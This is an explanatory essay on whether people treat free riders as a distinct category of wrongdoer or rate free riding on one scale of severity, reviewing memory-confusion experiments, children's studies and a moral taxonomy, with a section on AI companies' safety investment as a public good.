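# Is free riding a distinct moral category or a graded wrong? The evidence, applied to AI developers

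## What free riding is and what the question asks

Free riding is benefiting from a joint effort while intentionally not contributing one's share. Fare dodging is the textbook case. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* (2023), the philosopher Tim Juvshik describes a city whose inhabitants each pay a small amount towards a subway, in taxes or fares. Someone who pays nothing can still travel as long as most others pay, but if everybody stopped paying, there would be no trains.

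Contributors tend to get angry with free riders, and many punish them or cut back their own contributions. One view of this condemnation is that people treat free riders as a distinct type of wrongdoer, as separate from thieves as thieves are from bullies. A rival view is that people place all wrongs, including free riding, on one scale from trivial to terrible.

### Joint efforts and public goods

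Garrett Cullity (2025) distinguishes two forms of joint effort in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. People may pool resources to produce something that would not otherwise exist, as military volunteers do when they defend a country. Or they may each limit an activity that does damage when everybody engages in it, such as polluting. So a factory owner who keeps polluting while the neighbours cut back is free riding just as much as a citizen who dodges a tax.

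The word "intentionally" excludes people who would have contributed but could not. A villager who breaks a leg before the harvest and eats the village's bread all winter has benefited without working, but has not free ridden. In *The Psychosemantics of Free Riding*, the psychologists Delton, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) also require exploitive intent, the aim of keeping a benefit or avoiding a burden at the expense of contributors. On their account, someone who deliberately stops contributing because too many others have already stopped is not a free rider. Economists often use the term more loosely, for anyone who benefits without paying.

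Free riding arises from collective action problems, in which every member of a group would be better off if all of them did something than if none did, but their separate interests could leave them all worse off. Two friends who agree to meet at the cathedral but go to different cathedrals do not have this problem, because they want the same thing and only lack information.

In Cullity's analysis, three conditions make free riding tempting. What each member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, members probably lose more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's decision has little effect on anyone else's. A member can then reason that their contribution is unnecessary if the others produce the good and insufficient if they don't. In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that this problem is worse in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a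 meadow because each knows that the project fails if either drops out, but a thousand people will struggle to do so because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

If all thousand people find an excuse, the meadow stays wet, and nobody has taken a free ride because there is no drained meadow to enjoy. This is still a free rider problem, but free riding in the strict sense requires that some people contribute.

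The goods involved are usually public goods, which are benefits that non-contributors cannot be kept from and that one person's use does not diminish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a streetlight as one example. If one neighbour pays for it, he cannot stop another from walking home by its light, and her use leaves him with as much light as before. Other goods have only one of these two properties. Anyone can fish in the open sea, but a fish that one boat lands is gone for the others. A cinema can turn away people without tickets, though one more viewer in a half-empty hall costs the audience nothing. Technology can also change whether a good is public. Radio broadcasts were a public good while anyone with a receiver could tune in, but stopped being one when digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid.

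Free riding does not strictly require a public good. Hospital care is not a public good, because a hospital can turn patients away and a bed occupied by one patient is unavailable to the next. Yet a person who evades the taxes that fund a health service and then uses it is free riding on those who pay.

### Four firms and a common fund

Suppose four firms have 10 units of money each. Each firm can keep its money or put it in a common fund, and every unit in the fund returns 0.4 units to each of the four, including any that paid nothing. Each unit paid in returns 1.6 units in total, so the group gains, but the firm that paid it gets back only 0.4.

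| Firms that pay in their 10 units | Each of these ends with | Each firm that pays nothing ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

When all four pay, the fund holds 40 units and returns 16 to each. If the fourth firm keeps its money, the fund holds 30 and returns 12 to each firm. The fourth firm then has 22, including the 10 it kept. If nobody pays, each firm keeps its 10.

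Whatever the other three do, a firm ends up 6 units better off by keeping its money, because it saves 10 and loses only the 4 that its own payment would have returned. If all four keep their money, each finishes with 10 instead of the 16 it would have had if all had paid in. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. It arises only when each unit paid in returns between 0.25 and 1 to each firm. Below 0.25, the fund would destroy value and nobody should pay in. Above 1, every firm would profit from its own payment, so none would need persuading.

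The three firms that pay when the fourth holds out still have 12 each, more than the 10 they would have if the fund collapsed. But people dislike being the "sucker" whose contributions others ride on, and Cullity notes that this aversion can make them refuse to contribute even when contributing would leave them better off.

Now suppose a fifth firm arrives, also holding 10 units, and collects the same 0.4 per unit without paying in. It gets 16 from the fund of 40 and ends with 26. The original four still have 16 each, so its arrival has cost them nothing, but if it had paid in, each of them would have had 20. Whether the newcomer has harmed anybody depends on whether we compare what it did with staying away or with paying a share.

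### Three claims that people run together

The question of whether free riding is a distinct moral category or a graded wrong involves two claims about how people think, and it tends to bring in a claim about ethics.

One claim is that people treat free riders as a distinct category, meaning that they sort them apart from other wrongdoers by features other than how bad the act is. The rival idea is that the mind puts everyone who deliberately does wrong into one general category of moral violators. Delton and colleagues tested the two ideas by looking at which wrongdoers people confuse in memory. They expected several categories because different offenses call for different responses. Someone who is unfaithful to a spouse may still be a dependable partner in a group project, so a person who shunned all wrongdoers alike would lose useful partners. This argument gives a reason to expect separate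 categories, but the claim still needs evidence.

Another claim is that people judge free riding as a graded wrong, one whose badness varies by degree on a scale it may share with other wrongs. Severity is how bad people judge an act to be, and researchers usually measure it with ratings of wrongness or deserved punishment. In the example, a firm that pays in 8 units and keeps 2 costs each of the others 0.8 units, while a firm that pays nothing costs each of them 4. Observers who think the complete refusal is worse than the partial one are grading. They can also put other offences on the same scale. Suppose that all four firms pay in full, and one of them then steals 4 units from each of the other three. Its victims have 12 units each, the same as if it had paid nothing. Some observers will judge the theft worse and others may judge the two acts about equally bad, but both groups are rating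 them on one scale.

These two claims about the mind are compatible. Ice and water, for example, both have temperatures on one continuous scale, but people can tell them apart by hardness even when both are at zero degrees Celsius. Lukewarm and hot water, by contrast, differ only in temperature, so the line between them could go almost anywhere. In the same way, a person could rate all free riders and thieves on a single scale and still distinguish the two groups, even when a particular free rider and thief seem equally bad.

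So evidence that people punish large shirkers more than small ones does not count against a separate category. Evidence that observers distinguish free riders from thieves only because theft seems worse to them would count against it. In that case, "free rider" would only name a range of severity, and observers should stop distinguishing the two when the offences are equally severe.

The remaining claim is the ethical one that free riding may be wrong for a reason of its own. The fifth firm took nothing from the others, yet many people would say it behaved badly. Cullity finds it too weak to explain this by the small risk of harm that free riding might always carry, for instance by raising the burden on the remaining contributors. In a large group, the expected harm from one person is tiny, and plenty of innocent acts carry as much. The more common answer is that the free rider acts unfairly,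 by claiming an exemption that is only worth having because other people do not claim it too. If that is right, the wrong consists of more than the damage done.

Experiments on how people categorize wrongdoers cannot establish this ethical claim by themselves. People may distinguish burglars from embezzlers, although both do wrong by taking what belongs to someone else. They may also group together acts that are wrong for different reasons. Likewise, a philosophical argument that unfairness is a separate kind of wrong does not show how ordinary observers categorize people who act unfairly.

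### AI developers and safety investment

People apply the idea of free riding to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Five of them (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the agreement is voluntary. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time that a developer spends on making its systems less dangerous. It can mean collecting extra training data, or training a model further so that it avoids toxic answers and refuses to help with misconduct, as Tsoy (2026) describes in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats a company's computing power as fixed at any moment, so using more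 of it for safety research leaves less for serving customers and building stronger models. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them stood to gain, so a careful company also protects its rivals. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn that companies may spend too little on safety because they can benefit from what others spend. A developer that did so would resemble the firm that ends with 22 units. However, the comparison assumes that there is a joint effort and that each company owes it a share, and not every company accepts this. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), published four days before Meta signed the accord, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards because he thinks each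 company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

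## How people decide who is a free rider

Asking people to pick out the free riders from a set of descriptions would reveal little about whether they treat free riders as a distinct category, because they could do so even though they might not have divided the group that way on their own. Delton and colleagues avoided this problem with a memory confusion protocol, in which researchers infer how people sort others from their mistakes about who did what.

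Shelley Taylor and her colleagues introduced the method, often called the "Who said what?" paradigm, in 1978. In the usual version, described in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (2014), participants watch eight speakers make a series of comments, then take a surprise test matching each comment to its speaker. They make many mistakes, and those who have been sorting the speakers by sex more often credit one woman's comment to another woman than to a man.

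### Eight men on an island

Delton and colleagues replaced the conversation with a story about survival. Their participants, all undergraduates, read that a storm had damaged a plane's engines and stranded a group of men on a desert island. Some of the men were severely injured. The eight who were unhurt agreed to look for food and bring back whatever they found to share with everyone, including the injured. Each of the eight searched alone.

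A computer then showed what each of the eight men did on five days of foraging. Each man appeared once a day for ten seconds, in a photograph with a one-sentence caption, and the researchers asked the students only to form impressions of the men. On three of the five days, a man's caption described him bringing food back to camp. The researchers varied the captions for his other two days, 16 of the 40 captions in all, between two groups of four men. In the experiment on eating and losing food, for example, four men ate what they had found and the other four lost it by accident. Every man brought food back on the first day, and none had one of the varied captions two days in a row.

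The students then did a short unrelated task that cleared their short-term memory, followed by a surprise test. All eight photographs appeared on the screen, and the captions reappeared one at a time in random order. For each caption, the student clicked on the man "who did this". Finally, the students rated each man on seven-point scales, including how much he deserved punishment, how selfish, trustworthy and competent he was, and how much they would want him on their team.

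The researchers also tried to keep the photographs and foods from affecting how students sorted the men. They used photographs of young white men whom 16 other people had rated as about equally trustworthy and competent, and the computer reassigned the men's roles for each student. Another 63 people rated the foods, so that the meals some men ate were about as appetising as those other men lost. The instructions did not mention cheating or suggest that there were two types of men.

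### Scoring the mistakes

A student who gets a caption wrong has picked one of seven wrong faces, three from the same category as the right man and four from the other. Someone who clicked at random would therefore make more errors across categories than within them. To correct for this, Delton and colleagues multiplied the number of errors across categories by 3/4 and subtracted the result from the number of errors within categories to get the categorization score.

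Suppose a student makes 12 errors on the 16 captions that carried the manipulation, 8 within a category and 4 across. The score is 8 − (3/4 × 4) = 5. A student who clicks at random will get about 2 of the 16 captions right and make about 6 errors within a category and 8 across, which gives 6 − (3/4 × 8) = 0. A random clicker can still score above or below zero by luck, so the researchers looked at whether the average over all students differed from zero.

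The strength of the sorting is reported as r, which compares the average score with the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary from student to student. It is 0 when the average is 0, and about .7 when the average equals the standard deviation.

The 3/4 correction suits the island experiments because each divides the men in only one way. *Correcting for base rates in multidimensional “Who said what?” experiments* (2018) showed, with a simulation of more than 175,000 experiments, that when researchers divide the same people in two ways at once, for instance by sex and by race, the correction most of them had used gives biased estimates.

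Another objection does apply. In *Unraveling social categorization in the "Who said what?" paradigm* (1998), Klauer and Wegener argued that several processes produce these errors, including memory for the statement, the person and the person's category, and three kinds of guessing. A raw count of errors lumps them together. Flade (2020) explains in *Unpacking the boxes we put people in* that participants who have forgotten a statement altogether can only guess, and their guesses spread evenly over the faces. The score counts this forgetting as evidence that they did not sort the speakers, so it can understate how strongly people sort. Klauer and Wegener added statements that participants had never seen and let them answer "new", which makes it possible to estimate each process separately. Delton and colleagues did not do this and worked from the raw errors.

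Guessing could also raise the score. In *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* (2016), participants who recognized a face but had forgotten how the person behaved tended to guess that untrustworthy-looking people had cheated. This habit should cancel out in the island story, because an untrustworthy-looking man was as likely to be unlucky as greedy. But a student could still reason that the man who ate the crab on Tuesday probably ate the lobster on Thursday too. That mistake is still informative, because the student has remembered something about what sort of man he is. However, it doesn't show whether the student classified him while reading the story or only after seeing a stolen meal in the test caption.

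### Four possible rules

Delton and colleagues set out four rules that people might use to sort the men.

- Under the free rider strategy rule, someone who fails to contribute is a free rider if they have exploitive intent and others are contributing.
- Under the return rate rule, anyone who fails to contribute is a free rider, whatever the reason. In a variant, it is anyone who contributes less than the others.
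- Under the moral violator rule, free riders simply fall into the general category of people who deliberately do wrong.
- Under the arbitrary categorization rule, people will split any two sets of individuals that differ noticeably, whether or not the difference has anything to do with cooperation.

The researchers expected the free rider strategy rule to win because humans evolved in small foraging groups where honest people often came home with nothing. Among the Ache of Paraguay, men return empty-handed from four hunts in ten, and illness or injury can keep a forager from foraging for weeks or months. People who treated every empty-handed hunter as a free rider would soon have driven away good partners. Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, add that sharing food widely is beneficial when finding it depends on luck but not when it depends on effort,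 so people should care whether someone failed through bad luck or lack of effort.

The return rate rule comes from simple economic models of self-interest and from theories of learning by reward. A hungry person on the island gets the same amount of food from a man who lost a basket of peaches as from one who ate them.

This table shows whether each rule would lead students to split the eight men into two categories in each of the first four experiments.

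| What the two groups of men did | Free rider strategy | Return rate | Moral violator | Arbitrary categorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: ate the food, or lost it by accident | Split | No split | Split | Split |
| Study 2: did not look for food, or looked and found none | Split | No split | Split | Split |
| Study 3: lost food, or lost a personal item | No split | Split | No split | Split |
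| Study 4: lost food, or looked and found none | No split | No split | No split | Split |

The columns for the free rider strategy rule and the moral violator rule are identical because the only men who do anything wrong in these four experiments are free riders. We therefore can't determine from these experiments which rule people use. Delton and colleagues ran two more, Studies 5A and 5B, which compared free riders with violent men and with thieves.

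### Eating the lobster and losing the peaches

In Study 1, with 74 students, four of the eight men kept food for themselves. One checked that nobody was watching and then ate a lobster he had caught. The other four had accidents, such as slipping on a river rock and dropping their peaches in the water. All eight brought back food on three days out of five, so the group received the same amount from each.

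The students nonetheless confused the eaters with one another and the unlucky men with one another. The average categorization score was 3.40, with r = .70. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly five students in six would have scored above zero. On seven-point scales, the students rated the eaters higher than the men who had lost food for deserving punishment (4.06 against 3.12) and lower as potential team members (3.25 against 4.34). They rated the two groups about equally competent. The eaters' punishment rating was still only around the middle of the scale, perhaps because they had fed the group on the other three days.

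The eaters in this experiment also got more to eat, so students might have been keeping track of who got extra food, without caring about intentions. In Study 2, with 60 students, nobody got anything extra. Four of the men did not try (one took a nap instead of searching), and the other four searched hard and found nothing. The result was nearly the same, with an average score of 3.65 and r = .69. The students again thought the men who had not tried deserved more punishment (3.78 against 2.67).

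Students who saw a larger difference in intent between the two groups of men also sorted them more strongly. The correlation was .36 in the experiment with eaten food and .38 in the one with idle men, so perceived intent accounts for about a seventh of the variation between students in how strongly they sorted. In the second experiment, the students also considered the idle men less competent, but the size of that gap did not reliably predict how strongly they sorted. Controlling for it barely changed the link with intent.

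Confusions on the 24 captions about successful days showed no such pattern in either experiment. This fits the suspicion that the test captions themselves produced part of the pattern. If students had firmly labeled each man as they read, the labels might also have affected their mistakes about who had brought home the coconuts. But a label that formed only partway through the five days would have a weaker effect on those mistakes, so the absence of a pattern is only a hint.

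### Contributing less without meaning to

The return rate rule fails in both experiments, because the men contributed equally and the students still separated them. However, people might rely on contributions when these differ and intentions do not. Delton and colleagues tested this in Study 3, with 59 students. All the men tried to help, and all were a bit careless. Four brought food every day but twice lost something of their own, such as a watch. The other four twice lost the food they were carrying, so they delivered on three days instead of five.

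The students did sort these men into two groups (average score 2.55, r = .65), but they did not blame the low contributors. They rated the two groups almost equally deserving of punishment (2.57 and 2.56) and were about equally willing to have either on their team. The largest difference was in competence, where the men who lost food scored slightly lower (4.57 against 4.74). Delton and colleagues conclude that the students sorted the men by competence, not by whether they were free riders or cooperators.

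The evidence about blame is stronger than the evidence about competence. The competence gap was not significant on a standard two-sided test (p = .09), and neither was the correlation between that gap and the strength of sorting. The researchers count both as significant only by using a one-sided test, because they had predicted the direction in advance. An earlier check with 34 people does support them, since those people considered losing the group's food clearly less competent than losing a personal item.

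This experiment also shows that a high categorization score means little by itself. The students split the careless men almost as sharply as they had split greedy men from unlucky ones, even though there was no moral difference between them. The claim that people sort free riders as free riders therefore needs support from blame ratings as well as memory errors.

Delton and colleagues use the same experiment to argue against an economic explanation of their results, that people pay attention to intentions only because someone who shirked on purpose will probably contribute less next time. They say past deliveries should predict future contributions even better, so if the explanation were right, students should have avoided the men who kept losing food, yet the students were just as willing to work with them. However, the students put the lost food down to the situation more than to the man's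 personality (4.70 against 3.51), so they may not have expected him to lose food again. This weakens the argument, because someone who cares only about future contributions could reasonably forgive bad luck and still avoid a man who naps.

Study 4 tested whether the students would sort the men into groups over any difference at all. The researchers reused the captions about lost food from the first experiment and the captions about fruitless searches from the second, so every man had tried and had come back empty-handed on two days. The average score among the 67 students was 0.56 (r = .18), which is not reliably different from zero, and their ratings of the two groups did not differ either.

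Inattention probably doesn't explain this result, because the students made about 29 errors on the 40 captions, roughly as many as in the other experiments and fewer than the 35 that random clicking would produce. Klauer and Wegener's point that forgotten statements can hide real sorting is therefore less of a worry here, especially as the same captions produced high scores when the other half of the men were selfish. Given the spread of the scores, the true average probably lies between −0.2 and 1.3, so there may have been a little sorting, but much less than in the other experiments.

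A milder form of the arbitrary categorization rule could still be true, in which people sort others only by differences that matter in the situation. Delton and colleagues reply that finding food surely matters to people starving on an island. That is fair, but they tested only one morally neutral difference, between losing food and finding none. Those misfortunes are rather similar, and students might have sorted the men by a more vivid contrast.

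### Children aged four to ten

Undergraduates have years of experience with taxes, group projects and lazy flatmates, so they may have learned to care about intentions. Yang, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *In Defense of the Commons*, looked for the same reactions in children. In their basic story, four characters could each put chocolate into a magic piggy bank, which produced a cake for all of them to share. The cake was bigger if all four contributed than if only three did. In one version, a character kept the chocolate. In another, the character wanted to contribute but could not, for example because a pet had eaten it. Other children heard about characters who refused to work or could not work because of an injury. The children rated the characters from 1 (most negative) to 4 (most positive).

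| Age of children | Character who refused | Character who could not | Characters who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 2.05 | 2.44 | 3.74 |
| 6 to 10 | 2.06 | 3.00 | 3.83 |

There were 32 children in each age group. Both groups rated the refusers much lower than the contributors and rated characters with a good excuse more kindly, though the younger children gave the excuse less weight. Even the older children rated the unlucky character clearly below the contributors, whereas the undergraduates in Study 3 did not blame men who had lost the group's food. The two findings are not directly comparable, because on the island the full contributors also dropped things.

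Yang and colleagues then changed the story to find out what the children disliked. When three contributions were enough for the biggest cake, so the refusal did not harm the group, children rated the refuser 2.06, almost the same as in the standard story (2.13). When two of the four characters refused, so refusing was no longer unusual, the rating was 2.11. In another version, the children were not told what anybody received, and they still rated the refuser far below the contributor.

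The children also acted on these judgments. They could take something away from a character, and then give up one of their own stickers to punish a character further. They did both far more often to refusers than to contributors, though they punished less when they had to give up a sticker. When they had three sweets to hand out, they gave contributors 2.28 on average and refusers 0.86.

In the last of the six studies, 48 children aged four and five joined the game themselves. They thought they were playing online with three other children, but these were recordings. One recorded player kept a sticker while the others gave theirs up for a shared prize. The children liked that player less, were more likely to choose that player for punishment, and were less willing to build a tower with that player. Their reactions were much the same whether or not they lost the bigger prize because of the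 missing sticker.

Yang and colleagues think that gradual learning explains these results poorly. The gap between contributors and refusers was slightly wider among four- and five-year-olds than among nine- and ten-year-olds, even though the older children had had more time to learn the norm. Children also seem to punish free riders at a younger age than they punish unfair sharing between two other people. The researchers accept that this does not settle whether the tendency is innate. By age four, most children have heard adults tell them to share their toys and help tidy up, so they have had time to learn at least a simple version of the norm.

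These studies examined children's condemnation of free riders, not how children classify people. The children rated characters on a scale, and the researchers never compared free riders with other wrongdoers, so the results are consistent with free riding being either a graded wrong or a distinct category. More than three quarters of the children were European American, and most came from middle-class families.

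### Beyond undergraduates and stories

Delton and colleagues list several limits of their experiments. They tested only undergraduates, the story was hypothetical, the students had no stake in the group, and the photographs and captions were static and artificial. They point to field studies in small-scale societies, including one of a work party among the Shuar of Ecuador, where intentions also mattered.

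The most important of these limits may be that the captions made each man's actions and motive plain to students, whereas a real group often has to guess whether an absent member is ill or idle. The experiments therefore show that people use exploitive intent when they know about it, but provide much less evidence about how they decide when someone's motives are in dispute. The eight men had also explicitly agreed to share their food. Delton and colleagues leave open whether a person must agree to a joint effort to count as a free rider, or whether benefiting from it while being able to help is enough.

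Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the island experiments with a new sample. The closest is a study by the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen that used a memory confusion protocol in nationally representative surveys in the United States and Denmark. According to his summary in *Social Welfare and Evolved Intuitions about Helping* (2014), participants read about people who received help from either a friend or the government. Some were in trouble because they were lazy, others because they were unlucky despite making an effort. Americans and Danes paid equal attention to whether someone was lazy or unlucky, and stopped paying attention to where the help came from.

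The two countries have very different welfare states, so this is good evidence that the distinction between effort and luck is not peculiar to Californian students. It is less direct evidence about free riding, because a lazy person who accepts a friend's help may not be dodging a share of a joint effort. *Who Do We Remember?* (2026) used the same protocol to test whether people sort strangers by facial scars as well as by race and sex.

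*Merely Opting Out of a Public Good Is Moralized* (Delton, Nemirow and colleagues, 2013), a later paper from the Santa Barbara group, reports that people also condemn opting out, which means declining both to contribute to a joint effort and to take its benefits. The free rider strategy rule requires exploitive intent, so it should not count someone who opts out as a free rider, because they gain nothing at the contributors' expense. Similarly, children in the piggy bank studies disliked characters who refused to contribute, even when the children had heard nothing about who benefited. People may condemn a wider range of non-contributors than they would categorize as free riders.

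## Whether people sort free riders apart from thieves and violent people

The first four experiments could not show whether students recognized free riding in particular or simply divided the men into good and bad. In Studies 5A and 5B, Delton and colleagues therefore replaced the innocent men with other wrongdoers, so that all eight men had done something wrong. If people have only one category for wrongdoers, students should be equally likely to confuse any two of the men. If people keep free riders separate, students should confuse men within the same group more often than men from different groups.

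### Violent men and fuel thieves

Study 5A had 64 students. Four of the men were free riders, with the same captions as in Study 1, and ate what they had found on two of the five days. The other four brought food back every day, but on two days they also attacked someone. One of them delivered peaches to the camp, then picked a fight and beat someone up. All the attacks were unprovoked, because students might have excused a man who was hitting back.

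Students could have told these men apart just by separating violence from everything else. Study 5B, with 66 students, therefore replaced the violent men with thieves who stole from the group. One took the camp's communal cooking fuel to warm himself at night. The thieves and free riders had wronged the same people and gained by it, so students would need a finer distinction to tell them apart.

Students sorted the men by type of wrongdoing in both experiments. The categorization score averaged 2.02 in Study 5A (r = .49) and 1.62 in Study 5B (r = .50), both reliably above zero. This is evidence against the idea that people put all wrongdoers into one undifferentiated category. Delton and colleagues find the result for thieves more surprising, because stealing and free riding both involve agreements and property, and most theories of how people judge behaviour give no reason to separate them.

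However, the violent men in Study 5A also delivered food more often than the free riders, on five days rather than three. In Study 3, students had split a group of careless men who differed in just that way, so some of the sorting in Study 5A may have been based on deliveries rather than the type of wrong.

The captions also differed in subject. A student who remembered only that one man's caption involved food and another's involved the camp's fuel could get a positive score without thinking about morality. Delton and colleagues point to Study 4, where students did not sort men who had lost food from men who had found none, and to older evidence that people ignore eye-catching but meaningless visual differences. But the relevant captions in Study 4 were all about missing food, which makes them harder to tell apart than a stolen lobster supper and a stolen can of fuel.

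The sorting was also weaker than before. The average scores in Studies 1 and 2 were about twice as high, and even the score for the careless men in Study 3 was higher. This is probably because students in Studies 1 and 2 could use two differences, between guilty and innocent men and between free riders and everyone else. This experiment had no innocent men, so students could use only the type of wrong. The comparison is rough because each experiment had different students and partly different captions.

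### One label may be enough

The overall score combines the mistakes about both types of men. Delton and colleagues also calculated a separate score for each type, using only the eight captions that described that type's misbehaviour or bad luck.

| Experiment | Free riders' own score | Other men | Other men's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1.88 (r = .62) | Lost food by accident | 1.52 (r = .55) |
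| Study 2 | 2.45 (r = .69) | Searched and found none | 1.20 (r = .42) |
| Study 5A | 0.50 (r = .21) | Violent men | 1.51 (r = .53) |
| Study 5B | 0.68 (r = .31) | Thieves | 0.94 (r = .40) |

The free riders in Studies 1 and 5A had identical captions, but their score fell from 1.88 to 0.50 when the other men were violent. A score of 0.50 is only slightly above chance. If a student names the wrong man for six of the eight captions about eating food, random guessing would put about 2.6 of those six on another free rider, and a score of 0.50 corresponds to 2.9. The same calculation for the violent men gives 3.4.

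The free riders' score was statistically significant at the usual .05 level in Study 5B, but only at the .10 level in Study 5A. Across the 130 students in both experiments, the score averaged about 0.6, which is too high to attribute to chance. So students probably did have a slight tendency to group the free riders together.

Even a reliable score would not show that students had a label for free riders, because there were only two types of men and one label is enough to separate them. Suppose a student remembers that two of the four violent men were violent and has no label for anyone else. Asked who beat someone up, this student chooses one of those two, so every mistake falls on another violent man. Asked who ate the lobster, the student guesses among the other six, who are the four free riders and two violent men. Most of these mistakes fall on free riders, but many fall on the two violent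 men. On average, this student's score for the free riders is a third of the score for the violent men. The free riders' score in Study 5A was also about a third of the violent men's (0.50 against 1.51).

This match shows that the pattern in Study 5A could arise without any category of free riders, though it doesn't prove that students labelled only the violent men, since the ratio depends on how many men a student labels. Study 5B is better evidence of such a category. The two types of men had similarly low scores, as we would expect if students labelled a few free riders and a few thieves. A student who labelled only thieves, and missed some of them, should have produced a more lopsided result.

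Students could still tell free riders apart from other wrongdoers, but less clearly than they could tell the violent men apart.

### Worse than thieves, better than brawlers

After the memory test, students rated each man on the same seven-point scales as before. The questions were now about the times when he did something wrong or inappropriate, rather than the times when he did not bring food back. The full ratings are in *Supplemental Information For The Psychosemantics of Free Riding*, by Delton, Cosmides and colleagues.

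| Rating from 1 to 7 | Free riders (5A) | Violent men (5A) | Free riders (5B) | Thieves (5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves punishment | 4.18 | 4.50 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| Trustworthy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 3.60 | 3.80 |
| Selfish | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.54 | 4.28 |
| Likeable | 3.69 | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| Aggressive | 4.25 | 4.76 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Would work with him one-on-one | 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 3.67 |
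| Would have him on the team | 3.45 | 3.33 | 3.52 | 3.77 |

Students thought the violent men deserved more punishment than the free riders. They also liked the violent men less and would rather have worked one-on-one with a free rider. They considered the two types equally selfish, although the violent men had fed the group every day.

Students, however, found the thieves more trustworthy than the free riders (3.80 against 3.60) and less selfish (4.28 against 4.54), and were more willing to work with the thieves, alone or in a team. The small difference in how much punishment students thought each group deserved was not statistically significant.

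Free riding may have been rated worse than theft because of the examples in these captions, so the ratings don't show that people generally consider it worse. The theft was mild, and the man who took the fuel was cold, whereas the man with the lobster ate it in secret while injured people waited at the camp for food. A thief who took blankets from the injured would probably have received worse ratings than a man who skipped a day's foraging to take a nap.

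The two offences are also hard to tell apart on this island. The men had agreed to hand over whatever they found, so the lobster arguably belonged to the group as soon as somebody caught it, and eating it was stealing. Delton and colleagues distinguish failing to provide something promised from taking something the group already has. If the students made the same distinction, their concept of a free rider is quite precise, but they may only have noticed that some men ate and others took supplies.

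All the differences are small. The largest, between men who had beaten people up and men who had not touched anyone, is half a point. In Study 1, the gap between free riders and unlucky men was about one point on most scales. Students matched about three quarters of the captions to the wrong man, so many had probably forgotten who had done what by the time they gave their ratings. They rated free riders 4.25 for aggression when the other men were violent, but only 3.37 when the other men were thieves, which suggests that they blamed free riders for some of the violence.

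Delton and colleagues argued that people need separate categories because different wrongs call for different responses. The ratings only weakly support this. Students in Study 5A preferred free riders to violent men as one-on-one partners but had no clear preference between them as team members. This might mean that a violent man is a worse companion than a free rider but no worse a teammate, though the two gaps in ratings (0.28 and 0.12) are too close to show that students distinguished between the two situations. The researchers also found no sign that students had sorted the men by how bad they seemed.

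### Broad categories and narrow ones

Students might sort free riders apart from thieves and still put both in a larger category of bad people. Van Leeuwen, Park and Penton-Voak (2012), in *Another fundamental social category*, found evidence of the larger category. They gave 39 undergraduates a memory confusion task in which some sentences described people upholding or violating moral norms and others described people being competent or incompetent. The students confused violators with one another and upholders with one another, but they did not sort people by competence. This result fits poorly with Study 3, where Delton and colleagues attributed the sorting of the careless men to competence. But a study of only 39 people could easily have missed a weak effect, so its failure to find sorting by competence is weaker evidence than its finding that students sorted by morality.

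Their experiment compared good people with bad ones, while Studies 5A and 5B compared bad people with each other, so the results don't conflict. When one category is part of another, the comparison can affect which one people notice, as when someone thinks of a robin as a bird after seeing it next to a squirrel but as a songbird after seeing it next to a goose. Similarly, people may see a free rider as a wrongdoer when they compare him with an honest man, and as a free rider in particular when they compare him with a thief. Delton and colleagues accept that a general category of immoral people may exist alongside the narrower ones. They think the narrower rule either takes over when all the men are guilty or makes finer divisions within the general category.

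Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, mapped such a structure by asking people to predict behaviour. If we learn that robins have some biological trait, we are more confident that sparrows have it than that geese do, because we group robins with sparrows. Landy and Bartels applied the same reasoning to wrongdoing. Participants learned, for example, that a person had edged out someone else in a long queue, and then estimated how likely this person was to drive past an injured man without stopping, or to send round an email calling the boss an idiot. The researchers chose acts so that the types of violation were about equally wrong on average (5.20 to 5.26 on a nine-point scale), which stopped participants from grouping acts just because some types were worse than others.

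The 372 participants in the main study grouped wrongs both broadly and narrowly. Their average estimate linking one unfair act with another was 63%, compared with 57% for unfairness and disrespect for authority, 55% for unfairness and disloyalty, and 52% for unfairness and a failure to care for others. These types and bad manners formed one broad cluster. Acts that restricted other people's freedom lay further away, as did sexual and bodily taboos, for which the estimate was only 35%. The higher figure for two unfair acts suggests that unfairness remains a recognizable type within the broad cluster.

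People might have given taboo acts low estimates just because such acts are rare. Landy and Bartels checked this with another 367 people, who also estimated how likely each act was when they knew nothing about the person. Learning of an earlier wrong from the same broad cluster raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for a wrong from a different cluster.

This weakens the argument that a person who shunned all wrongdoers alike would lose useful partners. Someone who jumps queues may be a loyal colleague, but Landy and Bartels's participants treated queue-jumping as a warning about other types of behaviour. If that warning is often accurate, a broad category of rule-breakers is useful too. Landy and Bartels put all unfair acts in one group and did not test whether participants distinguished fare dodgers from queue-jumpers, so their study provides no direct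 evidence about free riders.

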